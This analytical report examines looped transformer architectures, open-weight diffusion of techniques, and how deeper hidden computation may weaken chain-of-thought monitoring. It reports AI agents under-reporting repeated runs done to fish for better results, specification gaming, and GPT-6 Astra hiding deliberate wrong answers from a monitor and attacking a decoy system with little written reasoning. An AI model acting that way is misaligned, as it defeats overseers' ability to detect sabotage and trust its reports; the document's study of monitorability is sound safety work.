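According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi Linear has 20 linear-attention layers and seven layers with multi-head latent attention (MLA). Each MLA layer caches 576 numbers per token, so the cache grows by about 8 KB per token at two bytes per number. With MLA in all 27 layers, it would grow by 31 KB per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a similar mix, with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

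By July 2026, the design had reached one of the largest open-weight models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 linear layers and 24 MLA layers. Linear layers can thus make up most of a leading model, but more than two and a half years after Mamba, they had not fully replaced attention.

Some developers tried linear attention and then dropped it. The Chinese company MiniMax used it in most layers of MiniMax-01 in January 2025, then returned to full attention in M2 that October. In Z.ai's tests for *GLM-5*, replacing half the attention layers of a 9-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, lowered its RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 75.3 to 64.0. A simpler version that reused more of the original weights scored 67.0. Both tests converted a finished model, so the losses could be smaller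 in a model trained with linear attention from the start.

Zamba, a hybrid model from 2024, also anticipated part of looping. It runs a single shared attention module at several depths among its Mamba layers. Like a looped transformer, it reuses weights to save memory, but different layers run between the repeats.

Looping spread slowly at first, and seven years passed between the Universal Transformer and the larger research models of 2025. Linear layers spread once developers found a mixture that kept most of the savings without losing too much accuracy. Sharing caches and repeating only the middle layers may help looping spread in the same way, but two products in one month, Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4, are too few to tell.

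## Whether the techniques would have spread anyway

A release speeds up the spread of a technique only to the extent that other developers would otherwise have obtained it later, at higher cost, or not at all. Suppose a company downloads Inkling 2 Mini and finishes its own looped model in February 2027. If it would otherwise have finished one in April, the release saved it two months. If it had already trained a looped model in October 2026, the release may have saved it some engineering work, but it already had the technique.

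Adoption after a release is easy to mistake for adoption because of it. For looping, the dates rule out some of the possible links.

### Eight years of looping

| Date | Event | What other developers got |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | A paper with the basic idea |
| February 2025 | Huginn | A paper and the weights of a 3.5B model |
| July 2025 | Mixture-of-Recursions | A paper on giving each token its own number of passes |
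| October 2025 | Ouro | A paper and the weights of 1.4B and 2.6B models |
| July 2026 | Nanbeige 4.2 3B | A report, weights and inference code |
| Early September 2026 | Press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping | An unconfirmed hint |
| September 2026 | SMELT | Estimates of how much training compute looping saves |
| 20 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | Weights, inference code and a model card |
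| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Paid access and a description of the method |

In *looped depth sharing*, Raschka traces a line from the Universal Transformer through the 2025 papers to the two November models. Anyone could already download Huginn, Ouro or Nanbeige's model by the time Inkling 2 Mini came out. Some of these demonstrations were expensive. The Decoder reported that Huginn's developers trained it on 4,096 AMD chips of the American supercomputer Frontier.

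Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 three days after Inkling 2 Mini was released, too soon for it to have been derived from that release. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. If adding the loop took about a tenth of the original training compute, as in Z.ai's test on a smaller model, it required roughly 500,000 H100 chip-hours. To finish that in three days, Z.ai would have needed about 7,000 chips, and it would have had no time left for its experiments on smaller models or for preparing a product.

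The press report about Astra is harder to rule out as a cause. It appeared about 11 weeks before GLM-5.4, and fewer than 300 chips could do the same training in that time. Z.ai could have reacted to the report or to Nanbeige's release in July, or it could have started work before either.

### Evidence of influence

Reused weights are the clearest sign that a release influenced later work. For example, *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (August 2026) reports that the released model was unusable as an agent on Apple computers without changes. The paper describes fixing five bugs, correcting the system prompt, and changing how the program reads long prompts so that it needed less memory. These repairs would have been impossible without the released weights.

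Open weights can also influence another model through its training data, without passing on their architecture. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of the first Inkling.

Copied code often leaves traces, such as unusual option names or mistakes that match the original. Developers may also state what they adopted. Z.ai names DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the model card of *GLM-5*, which confirms that it adopted that technique.

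A citation is weaker evidence, because researchers also cite work they found after finishing their own. Zhu and colleagues cite the Universal Transformer, Huginn and Mixture-of-Recursions in the Ouro paper, along with older methods for sharing weights in machine translation. These citations show that they knew the earlier work, but not which parts they would have worked out for themselves.

Similar designs are even weaker evidence that developers copied one another. Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4 repeat only their middle layers. So does Dory1.0 4B, another model in Raschka's list, which runs its 20 middle layers twice between an opening and a closing set of eight. But Huginn already had separate opening and closing layers in early 2025. Developers could have taken the layout from Huginn, or chosen it because the first and last layers serve special functions.

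According to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian news report, Z.ai chose conversion because looped models trained from scratch had a poor record. It therefore knew of earlier attempts, its own or other people's. This explanation suggests that Z.ai drew on research rather than a particular product, and there is no public sign that it reused anyone's looped weights or code.

The dates also complicate the counterfactual claim. Suppose either Inkling 2 Mini or GLM-5.4 alone would persuade a third company to try looping. Removing one of them would change nothing, so by the counterfactual test neither release made a difference, even though the company acted because of them. A developer deciding whether to publish its own model can reasonably ask what that single release adds, but a government writing a rule for all developers has to ask what would happen if none of them published,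 which could have a much larger effect.

### How much progress one technique represents

The value of getting a technique early depends on how much it improves a model and how quickly other improvements overtake it. Researchers usually measure these improvements by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same quality.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every nine months. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and combined the results with published figures for other innovations. Together, these innovations explained a factor of less than 100. When they compared models of different sizes, they found that most of the remaining gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs,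 an older kind of recurrent network, with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. In total, they could explain a factor of 6,930.

*SMELT* estimates that looping saves 6.8% to 18% of training compute. At one doubling every nine months, that saving is worth about one to two and a half months of ordinary progress, so a company that kept looping secret for a year would not gain a year's lead. This rough calculation leaves out the memory that looping saves, which matters a lot on a laptop, and any gain in reasoning that the average prediction error doesn't capture.

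The 22,000-fold estimate ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from fairly small experiments. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a more recent estimate by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

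Part of METR's evidence was a plot of test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. The scores rose about twice as fast from around October 2025. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison period began in March 2024, and the scores come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

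Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. The study also covers only one company and only abilities that are easy to measure, and the published findings don't separate architecture from data or training methods. But if progress is twice as fast, an advantage that equaled two months of progress at the old pace now equals only one.

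### Why scale matters

If a technique's benefit grows with model size, a small laboratory can test it properly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Raschka points out that anyone who had tested only the smallest version of Mixture-of-Recursions would have rejected a method that often helped larger models.

Large demonstrations, such as Z.ai's with GLM-5.4, give other developers information that they can't get cheaply. Publishing the weights makes the developer's claims easier to check. SMELT's experiments on smaller models had already reduced the uncertainty somewhat, but nobody knows whether the saving holds at the scale of the largest models.

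### The gap between open and closed models

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long companies' advantages last. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged about three months, based on when open and closed models reached the same score on its Capabilities Index. In mid-2026, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models and third among all available models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

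Neither figure measures how long a technique stays secret. Open developers can close the gap with more data, more computing power or training examples generated by a competitor's model, without learning how that model works. They may also tune their models for popular tests. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models. METR saw three at Anthropic that were better than anything available to the public, so the true gap is larger than these figures show.

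Open-weight developers weren't behind in publishing looping. Nanbeige's model came out more than a month before Astra. If Astra does use looping, OpenAI may have started earlier, but it withheld the details of its own version, while anyone could read about the principle.

### Whether companies can keep a technique secret

When universities and competitors publish an idea, as they did with looping, a company can't keep it secret, but it can still withhold its own results and recipe, at least until employees leave. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* says that Mira Murati left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She focused on recruiting top researchers, especially from OpenAI.

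Murati left OpenAI about two years before Astra's release, and no public evidence shows that she or her colleagues took knowledge of looping with them. People who change jobs can remember which experiments failed even if they take no files, and that knowledge may save a new employer months. But she and her colleagues had enough published work to start from without it.

Journalists can also reveal what a company is working on. About two days before Astra came out, The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, though Raschka considers it highly likely. The report gave competitors a reason to take the method seriously, but it didn't include the details needed to reproduce OpenAI's version, such as which layers repeat or how the training works.

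It is hard to measure how much it helps to know that a better method exists. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI training systems, gave AI agents a training script that reached its target in 3,290 steps and told them that a better method existed. The latest claimed record was 2,600 steps. The agents had to find the improvements themselves, and the winning improvements changed the optimiser, for example by limiting the size of updates or averaging the weights near the end of training. Comparing these agents with an otherwise identical group that didn't know about a better method would show how much the hint helped.

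### Can AI agents reinvent a method?

If AI systems could quickly reinvent any unpublished technique, withholding weights or papers would achieve little. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether models could reinvent Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method from early 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to develop a method that would beat a strong existing one.

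Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a starting codebase and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Over similar running times, and counting only the changes the task allowed, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reported misleading results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and Sol's didn't mention them. A company using such agents to reproduce a competitor's method would have to check their work carefully, which would add to the cost.

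Epoch AI then looked at models that already knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so knowing the idea wasn't enough to reproduce it.

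The experiment covers one training method and a handful of models, and it used less computing power than a large company would spend on a promising idea. It also provides little evidence about whether a company could discover looping, because the idea has been public since 2018. It is better evidence about the unpublished parts of a recipe, which a competitor would have to work out by experiment.

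AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure on two broader problems. Researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed and rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for AI models unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' papers and may have preferred their own approach, but giving up that early is a serious weakness regardless.

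Agents do better when a task is small and has a clear score. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. It reports that Fable 5 set a record and also exploited loopholes in the rules.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on the company's own projects, agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates suggest that rebuilding a published method is getting easier, even if inventing one remains hard.

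### What weights add to a paper

One argument that weights add a great deal is that research is hard to reproduce from a paper. In 2025 OpenAI tested this with PaperBench, a set of 20 machine-learning papers to reproduce without the original code. Inc. Russia reported that eight doctoral students scored 41.4% after 48 hours. The best AI model at the time scored 21%. Models have improved greatly since then, but the students' score still shows how much work it can take to turn a paper into a working program. The students might have done much better with a few more weeks.

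Looped models have problems of this kind, such as the faulty exit gate in Marchenko and colleagues' first attempt to rebuild Ouro. The mistake was in the training, so published weights would not have prevented it, but they did provide a working model to compare with. Published inference code helps more directly, because AI agents often fail to write it themselves. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs.

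Released files can also contain settings that the developer didn't explain. In *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, a user of Nanbeige's model lists five settings missing from the explanatory notes in the configuration code. One controls the number of passes, and another controls the weight given to each loop in training. The user had been running the model with more than the two passes it was trained for. This kind of experiment is easy with the released weights but would otherwise require training a looped model first.

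Perhaps the best argument that releasing weights has a large effect is that most people who use a technique never study it. A company that wants a capable model on its staff's laptops can download Inkling 2 Mini today. If only a paper had been published, the company would have to train a model itself or wait for someone else to do so, and most companies would wait.

The argument that open-weight release has little effect on the spread of techniques is strongest for large AI companies. Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak", and the basic operation is indeed simple enough to describe in a sentence. The hard parts are choosing which layers to loop, keeping training stable and managing memory. The finished weights show which layers were chosen and, together with the code, much of how memory is managed, but they show little about how training was kept stable. A large company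 can run its own experiments on all three problems.

Boss Zhipin and Z.ai, which developed two of the three looped models released since July, also seem not to have needed anyone else's looped weights. Boss Zhipin trained Nanbeige from scratch, and Z.ai started from its own GLM-5. Thinking Machines Lab started from its own larger set of experts, and there is no sign that it used another developer's looped model either. Even if Thinking Machines Lab had published nothing, a fourth large developer could have examined Ouro and Nanbeige's model, used SMELT's measurements for planning and followed Z.ai's description.

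Inkling 2 Mini probably saved large developers a few weeks at most, mainly by giving them another reason to try looping. It could have saved small teams and ordinary users many months, because they can't train a comparable model. The promised weights of GLM-5.4 wouldn't have been a substitute for them, because that model has about 28 times as many parameters as Inkling 2 Mini and won't fit on a laptop. Another company would have had to release a small looped model of similar quality, and nobody had announced one.

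## Whether deeper computation weakens monitoring

The worry about looping goes back to July 2025, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on reading models' written reasoning as a safety measure. Their subtitle called it "a new and fragile opportunity". Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, take up its central claim, that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks because it has no other way to carry out a long series of dependent steps. They add that a different architecture could remove this need. Applied to looping, the argument goes as follows:

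1. A forward pass has a fixed depth, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens.
2. Overseers can read those tokens and understand them.
3. A model that does more computation per token can complete more steps before it writes anything.
4. A monitor that reads the text therefore sees less of the reasoning behind the model's actions.

The limit on depth applies only to steps that depend on one another. A network can check in ten layers whether a string of 1,024 digits contains an odd number of ones, by combining neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) use this example in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* to explain why transformers often don't need to track a changing state step by step. Other problems probably have no such shortcut. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely believed conjectures imply that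 shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems. Evading an overseer presumably takes planning, but nobody knows how much depth it needs.

Overseers can understand a model's reasoning text mainly because models learn from human writing, which gives tokens their usual meanings. Training that rewards only correct answers may weaken the link between tokens and those meanings. Limited depth can force a model to reason through tokens, but the tokens may still not mean what they appear to mean.

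More computation also may not lead to less written reasoning, since a model that can do something silently may still write it out. Even if some of the reasoning goes unwritten, a monitor can still check what the model does. That works well for an agent that deletes files, but badly for one that deliberately does poor research, because the result looks like an honest failure.

### Measuring unwritten computation

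Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations and marking the points where it produces readable text. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest path between such points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Counting layers is cruder, because developers disagree about what counts as a layer. In the circuit, a multiplication counts as one step. Adding n numbers counts as log₂(n) steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add pairs in parallel.

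A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output needs nine steps. The first hidden layer needs two, a multiplication and an activation function. The second needs four, because it also adds four numbers, which takes two steps. The output needs three.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. At the maximum text length, the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens, so lengthening the text from about 1,000 tokens to 131,000 adds only 140 steps.

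Feeding internal states back into the model makes a much larger difference. A model that reasons this way for 1,000 steps, without readable text in between, has about 1,000 times the opaque depth of one forward pass. If it can also store internal states in lasting memory and build on them later, the size of the network no longer limits that depth.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes rules for deciding which text counts as readable. The model must have learned the tokens' meanings from human material such as prose or code, it can't use an expanded set of tokens or mixtures of them, and training can't send gradients back through them. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

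layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. IFM's 32B model has 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and a maximum length of 524,288 tokens. That gives 64 × (52 + 19 + 17) = 5,632 steps, and running the whole stack twice would double it to 11,264.

Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 in open-weight models with ordinary written reasoning. Depth has grown so slowly that Redwood considers even a doubling equivalent to years of normal scaling.

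These figures describe how much hidden computation a model has room for, which may be far more than it uses. They also stay the same if training turns the written reasoning into gibberish, because Redwood Research wanted a measure that companies could calculate before training a model. The no-CoT time horizon measures ability more directly. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can do without writing a chain of thought.

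### Looping and feedback between tokens

A looped transformer repeats layers only within one token, and the next token starts again from the first layer. The new token can attend to earlier tokens, but normally only to their states from the same depth or below. Mozer and colleagues point out that if a model updates a hidden state with each token, each update has to happen in a higher layer than the one before. Looping adds depth, but the model still runs out of it eventually.

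Some newer designs remove that limit by passing internal states from one token to the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the ordinary written token but combine it with the final internal state from the previous step. If h is that state and e is the list of numbers for the token just written, the next input is

(W × h) ⊙ σ(G × e).

W and G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the state gets through.

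A token from IFM's vocabulary of 250,624 carries at most about 18 bits. A state of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 81,920 bits, although a model could use only a fraction of that reliably. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

Wang and colleagues stress that their design doesn't increase the total depth of generation. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also runs its layers 1,000 times in sequence. But the ordinary model must turn its results into text before they can return to the first layer, while the full-bandwidth transformer can also send them back as numbers. Redwood Research therefore multiplies the full-bandwidth transformer's opaque depth by the number of tokens.

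The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, adding feedback only for the last quarter of training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the best version scored 73.1% on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, with feedback and an extra pass over the prompt. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%.

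Before that fine-tuning, feedback often shortened the model's written reasoning on competition maths problems. The effect was weaker afterwards, perhaps because the fine-tuning examples came from models that write out every step. If so, training the model on its own reasoning might shorten it again, but Wang and colleagues left this for later work.

So far, the model doesn't seem to use long hidden chains of feedback. The researchers tried to reconstruct its internal states from finished text by running the text through the model several times, processing all the tokens in parallel on each pass. Three passes were enough to predict the same next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes allow only two feedback steps in a row, so longer chains apparently made little difference. The test covered just four answers, averaging 420 tokens, from a small model that had trained with at most three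 passes. More training could change the result.

Research on such designs continues. *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) describes sending the final state to the next token, along with the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps. The stated aim is to give early layers access to deeper computation, which ordinary attention doesn't provide.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Training can make it shorter or less faithful in any architecture, so a drop in monitorability doesn't show that a model loops. Looping doesn't necessarily reduce monitorability either, since a looped model can write long, faithful explanations.

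However, looping can create feedback between tokens if the passes share a cache. Ouro can be set to keep only the last pass's keys and values during generation. The first pass on a new token then reads entries that the fourth pass computed for earlier tokens. This lets late results return to an early stage without becoming text, along a hidden path that grows with every token. Ouro was trained without this path, so it may not use it, but further training with the shared cache could teach it to. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reads the first pass's entries, which doesn't create such a path.

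### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, after The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used looping, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

The reply doesn't directly confirm that Astra uses a looped architecture. Pachocki and several colleagues came close to confirming it when they said, according to Fortune (2026), that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka notes that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's description.

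Pachocki presumably feared that competitors would give up readable reasoning if they thought OpenAI already had. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial decline in monitorability from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
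|---|---|---|
| Maths tasks done without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Monitor detects deliberate wrong answers when the model tries to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The UK AI Security Institute made the time estimates. To test deliberate wrong answers, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, but only Astra could usually keep its intention out of the reasoning text when told to. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote less, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning, but a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every one.

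OpenAI's tests without such instructions also showed a decline. Most of it came from shorter reasoning, including more cases where Astra wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap closed, but not on one set of health questions. On those questions, a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its text gave a reason that seemed independent of the change. Greater depth doesn't obviously explain this failure of faithfulness.

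One result supports the original argument. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while it worked on a programming task. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so the model couldn't solve them without writing. A monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work. Long reasoning still seems to need readable text, even for Astra, but Astra can do much harder tasks without any than earlier models could.

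*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, from a wider set of tasks. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra came close to the top of their test, so the estimate is rough, but it is years ahead of the forecast. Astra also did much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, as expected from a deeper model, but better training could have the same effect.

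OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, alongside the ability to work without written reasoning. Its statement doesn't address whether architecture contributed to the longer time horizon or the shorter reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks greater depth could have been a significant factor. This view seems fair, because outsiders don't know how deep Astra or Sol is.

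Raschka doubts that looping explains the short reasoning. He argues that a capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less text to correct them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doesn't think people consider Sol much less interpretable as a result. This is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as proof of looping. But Sol may well still be harder to monitor than Luna, because OpenAI's tests show that monitors generally do better with longer text.

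### Checking the depth figures

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why Pachocki's reply is about effective depth rather than looping itself. If working out a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of computation, a model with a depth of 100 would have to write down its progress several times, whether or not it used loops. On this view, a looped model is no worse for monitoring than an ordinary one with the same effective depth.

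The table applies this test to the open looped models. The last column is only a rough guide, because it uses the 88 steps per layer calculated for IFM's model, and the models differ in width, text length and type of attention.

| Model | Stored layers | Layer applications per token | Increase | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | 44 | 2× | 3,900 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 48 | 2× | 4,200 |
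| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 106 | 1.4× | 9,300 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 192 | 4× | 16,900 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 8 | 132 | 16.5× | 11,600 |
| Huginn, 64 passes | 8 | 260 | 32.5× | 22,900 |

Inkling 2 Mini has an effective depth of 48, which equals the number of layers in GPT-2 and is half the 96 in GPT-3. GLM-5.4 is only slightly deeper than GPT-3. Both models are within the range of ordinary transformers. Of the models in the table, only Huginn with 64 passes clearly exceeds Redwood Research's figure of 17,000.

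The table also shows that depth is a limited warning sign. Huginn with 32 passes is deeper than GLM-5.4, but it has 3.5 billion parameters to GLM-5.4's roughly 750 billion, so it almost certainly can't do harder tasks than GLM-5.4 without writing out its reasoning. Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take, while size and training affect what it can accomplish in each one.

Pachocki's comparison is reassuring about extreme designs, but it still allows for a considerable change in depth. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If it had 120, as Alexander guesses, Astra could have up to 240 layer applications. If "within a factor of two" also covers Sol, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol, with Sol at half GPT-4's depth and Astra at twice. Pachocki also didn't say whether he was counting the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which matters if the passes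 share a cache. Astra's time horizon is about 8.6 times Sol's, so even if the change in depth was modest, it accompanied a large change in what the model can do unseen.

### When more depth becomes a different kind of model

The threshold approach sets a limit on hidden computation. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses a definition by the researcher Fabien Roger. Under this definition, a model still relies on text as long as no path in its computation has more than 100,000 "heavy" serial operations without passing through text. Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in internal states instead of words.

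If each layer counts as about four heavy operations, Huginn would need more than 6,000 passes per token to reach the threshold. A 64-layer model with feedback between tokens would reach it after about 400 tokens, less than a page of text. But the threshold is very lenient, as Astra's developer was worried by what is probably a tiny fraction of that depth.

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a rule based on the type of design rather than a numerical limit. In current models, reasoning has to pass through natural language before it can return to the first layer, so the post would count any recurrence in internal states as neuralese. Such a rule is clear, and companies can't weaken it by gradually raising a threshold. Taken literally, though, it would forbid a model that runs 24 layers twice but allow one with 48 separate layers,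 although both have the same depth.

A better dividing line is probably whether the hidden path can keep growing as the model writes. In an ordinary transformer, or a looped one with separate caches, each new token barely lengthens this path. With feedback between tokens, a model can continue a hidden line of reasoning for as long as it generates text. Looped models would still need a limit on passes, because a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning for a single token in a few hundred passes.

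Alexander gives some reasons why developers might not want that many passes anyway. Each pass uses computation that could go towards writing more tokens. Models also learn to reason in words from human writing, and there is no comparable supply of examples for reasoning in internal states. Both problems could become less important as training methods improve.

### Who controls the number of passes

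OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers, so it can limit how often the model loops, if it loops at all. Anyone running an open-weight model can change the limit. Huginn and Thinking Machines Lab's variable-loop model even let users choose the number of passes. With Inkling 2 Mini's layout, ten passes through the 12 middle layers would mean 12 + 12 × 10 = 132 layer applications, the same number Huginn makes with 32 passes.

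Increasing the number of passes doesn't automatically make a model better at hidden reasoning. Ouro, for example, scored lower on maths with extra passes. But someone with the weights can train the model further at a higher number of passes, which customers of a closed model normally can't do.

A private user who raises the number of passes mostly reduces their own ability to oversee the model. The risk to others is greater when a company runs many agents and relies on their written reasoning to catch problems. Such a company might increase the number of passes to get better results without realising that this weakens its monitoring.

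Feedback between tokens could also spread through open weights. Wang and colleagues designed their method to start from an ordinary, partly trained model, and they published the code. A developer could try it on an open-weight base model without repeating the earlier training, although nobody knows how well it would work on a large model.

Open release makes the depth of a model's computation easier to check. Outsiders spent days arguing about one sentence from Pachocki because they couldn't inspect Astra. The released files for Inkling 2 Mini show its layers, its passes and how it handles the cache, so anyone can calculate how much computation it can do between tokens.

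## What tests on open looped models have found

Several groups have changed the number of passes in downloadable looped models and measured the effects. More passes let a model do more without writing out its reasoning. The effects on monitoring have been modest and uneven so far. The groups disagree more about what happens inside the loop.

### One model at different numbers of passes

Thinking Machines Lab released the variable-loop model TML-d24-varloop-research with Inkling 2 Mini. According to Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), a Japanese page about models for home computers, it is the same size as Inkling 2 Mini and loops the same layers. One pass gives 24 layer applications, three give 48, and five, the most used in training, give 72. The weights are the same at every setting, so differences between settings can't come from different training data.

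Thinking Machines Lab compared the model's no-CoT time horizon at one pass and at three. Researchers usually measure such a horizon as follows:

1. They collect questions of varying difficulty and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each.
2. They make the model answer immediately, without writing any reasoning.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. They take the time at which the curve crosses 50% as the horizon.

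A common choice of curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, H is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three, growing slightly more than effective depth, which doubled. If b were 1.5, the success rate would rise from 22% to 50% on a 37-second task and from 85% to 95% on a 5-second task. The horizon is still short compared with Astra's, which was about 50 times as long on the UK AI Security Institute's maths tasks, although different tasks can give quite different horizons.

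One pass is a poor baseline, however. In Local Model Watch's table, the model scored 0.7% on the programming test DeepSWE with one pass, 47.4% with three and 48.2% with five. It is barely usable as a programming agent with one pass, so part of the longer horizon may come from a general improvement that would also show up in its written reasoning. Comparing three passes with five would be better, because the coding scores are nearly the same. The company's serial-reasoning test, on which scores kept rising up to ten passes, is better evidence that depth itself helps.

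Thinking Machines Lab also tested whether the model would sabotage its work as an agent, and found no upward trend with more passes. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable agent has more opportunity to do damage. But if the model rarely attempted sabotage at any number of passes, the test had little chance of showing whether extra passes would help it hide an attempt.

### Legible and faithful reasoning

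The model's chain of thought got shorter with more passes but stayed legible, though *20 ГБ и ноутбук* points out that this is the developer's own assessment. Legible reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. For example, if a multiple-choice question includes a remark that a professor favours B, a model might choose B because of the remark but write a derivation that leaves it out. That would mislead anyone who relied on the derivation. Cryptic shorthand, on the other hand, could record every real step in a form that few people can read.

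Researchers can test legibility by asking people or another model to follow the text, but to test faithfulness they have to change something that affects the answer, such as the remark about the professor, and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence.

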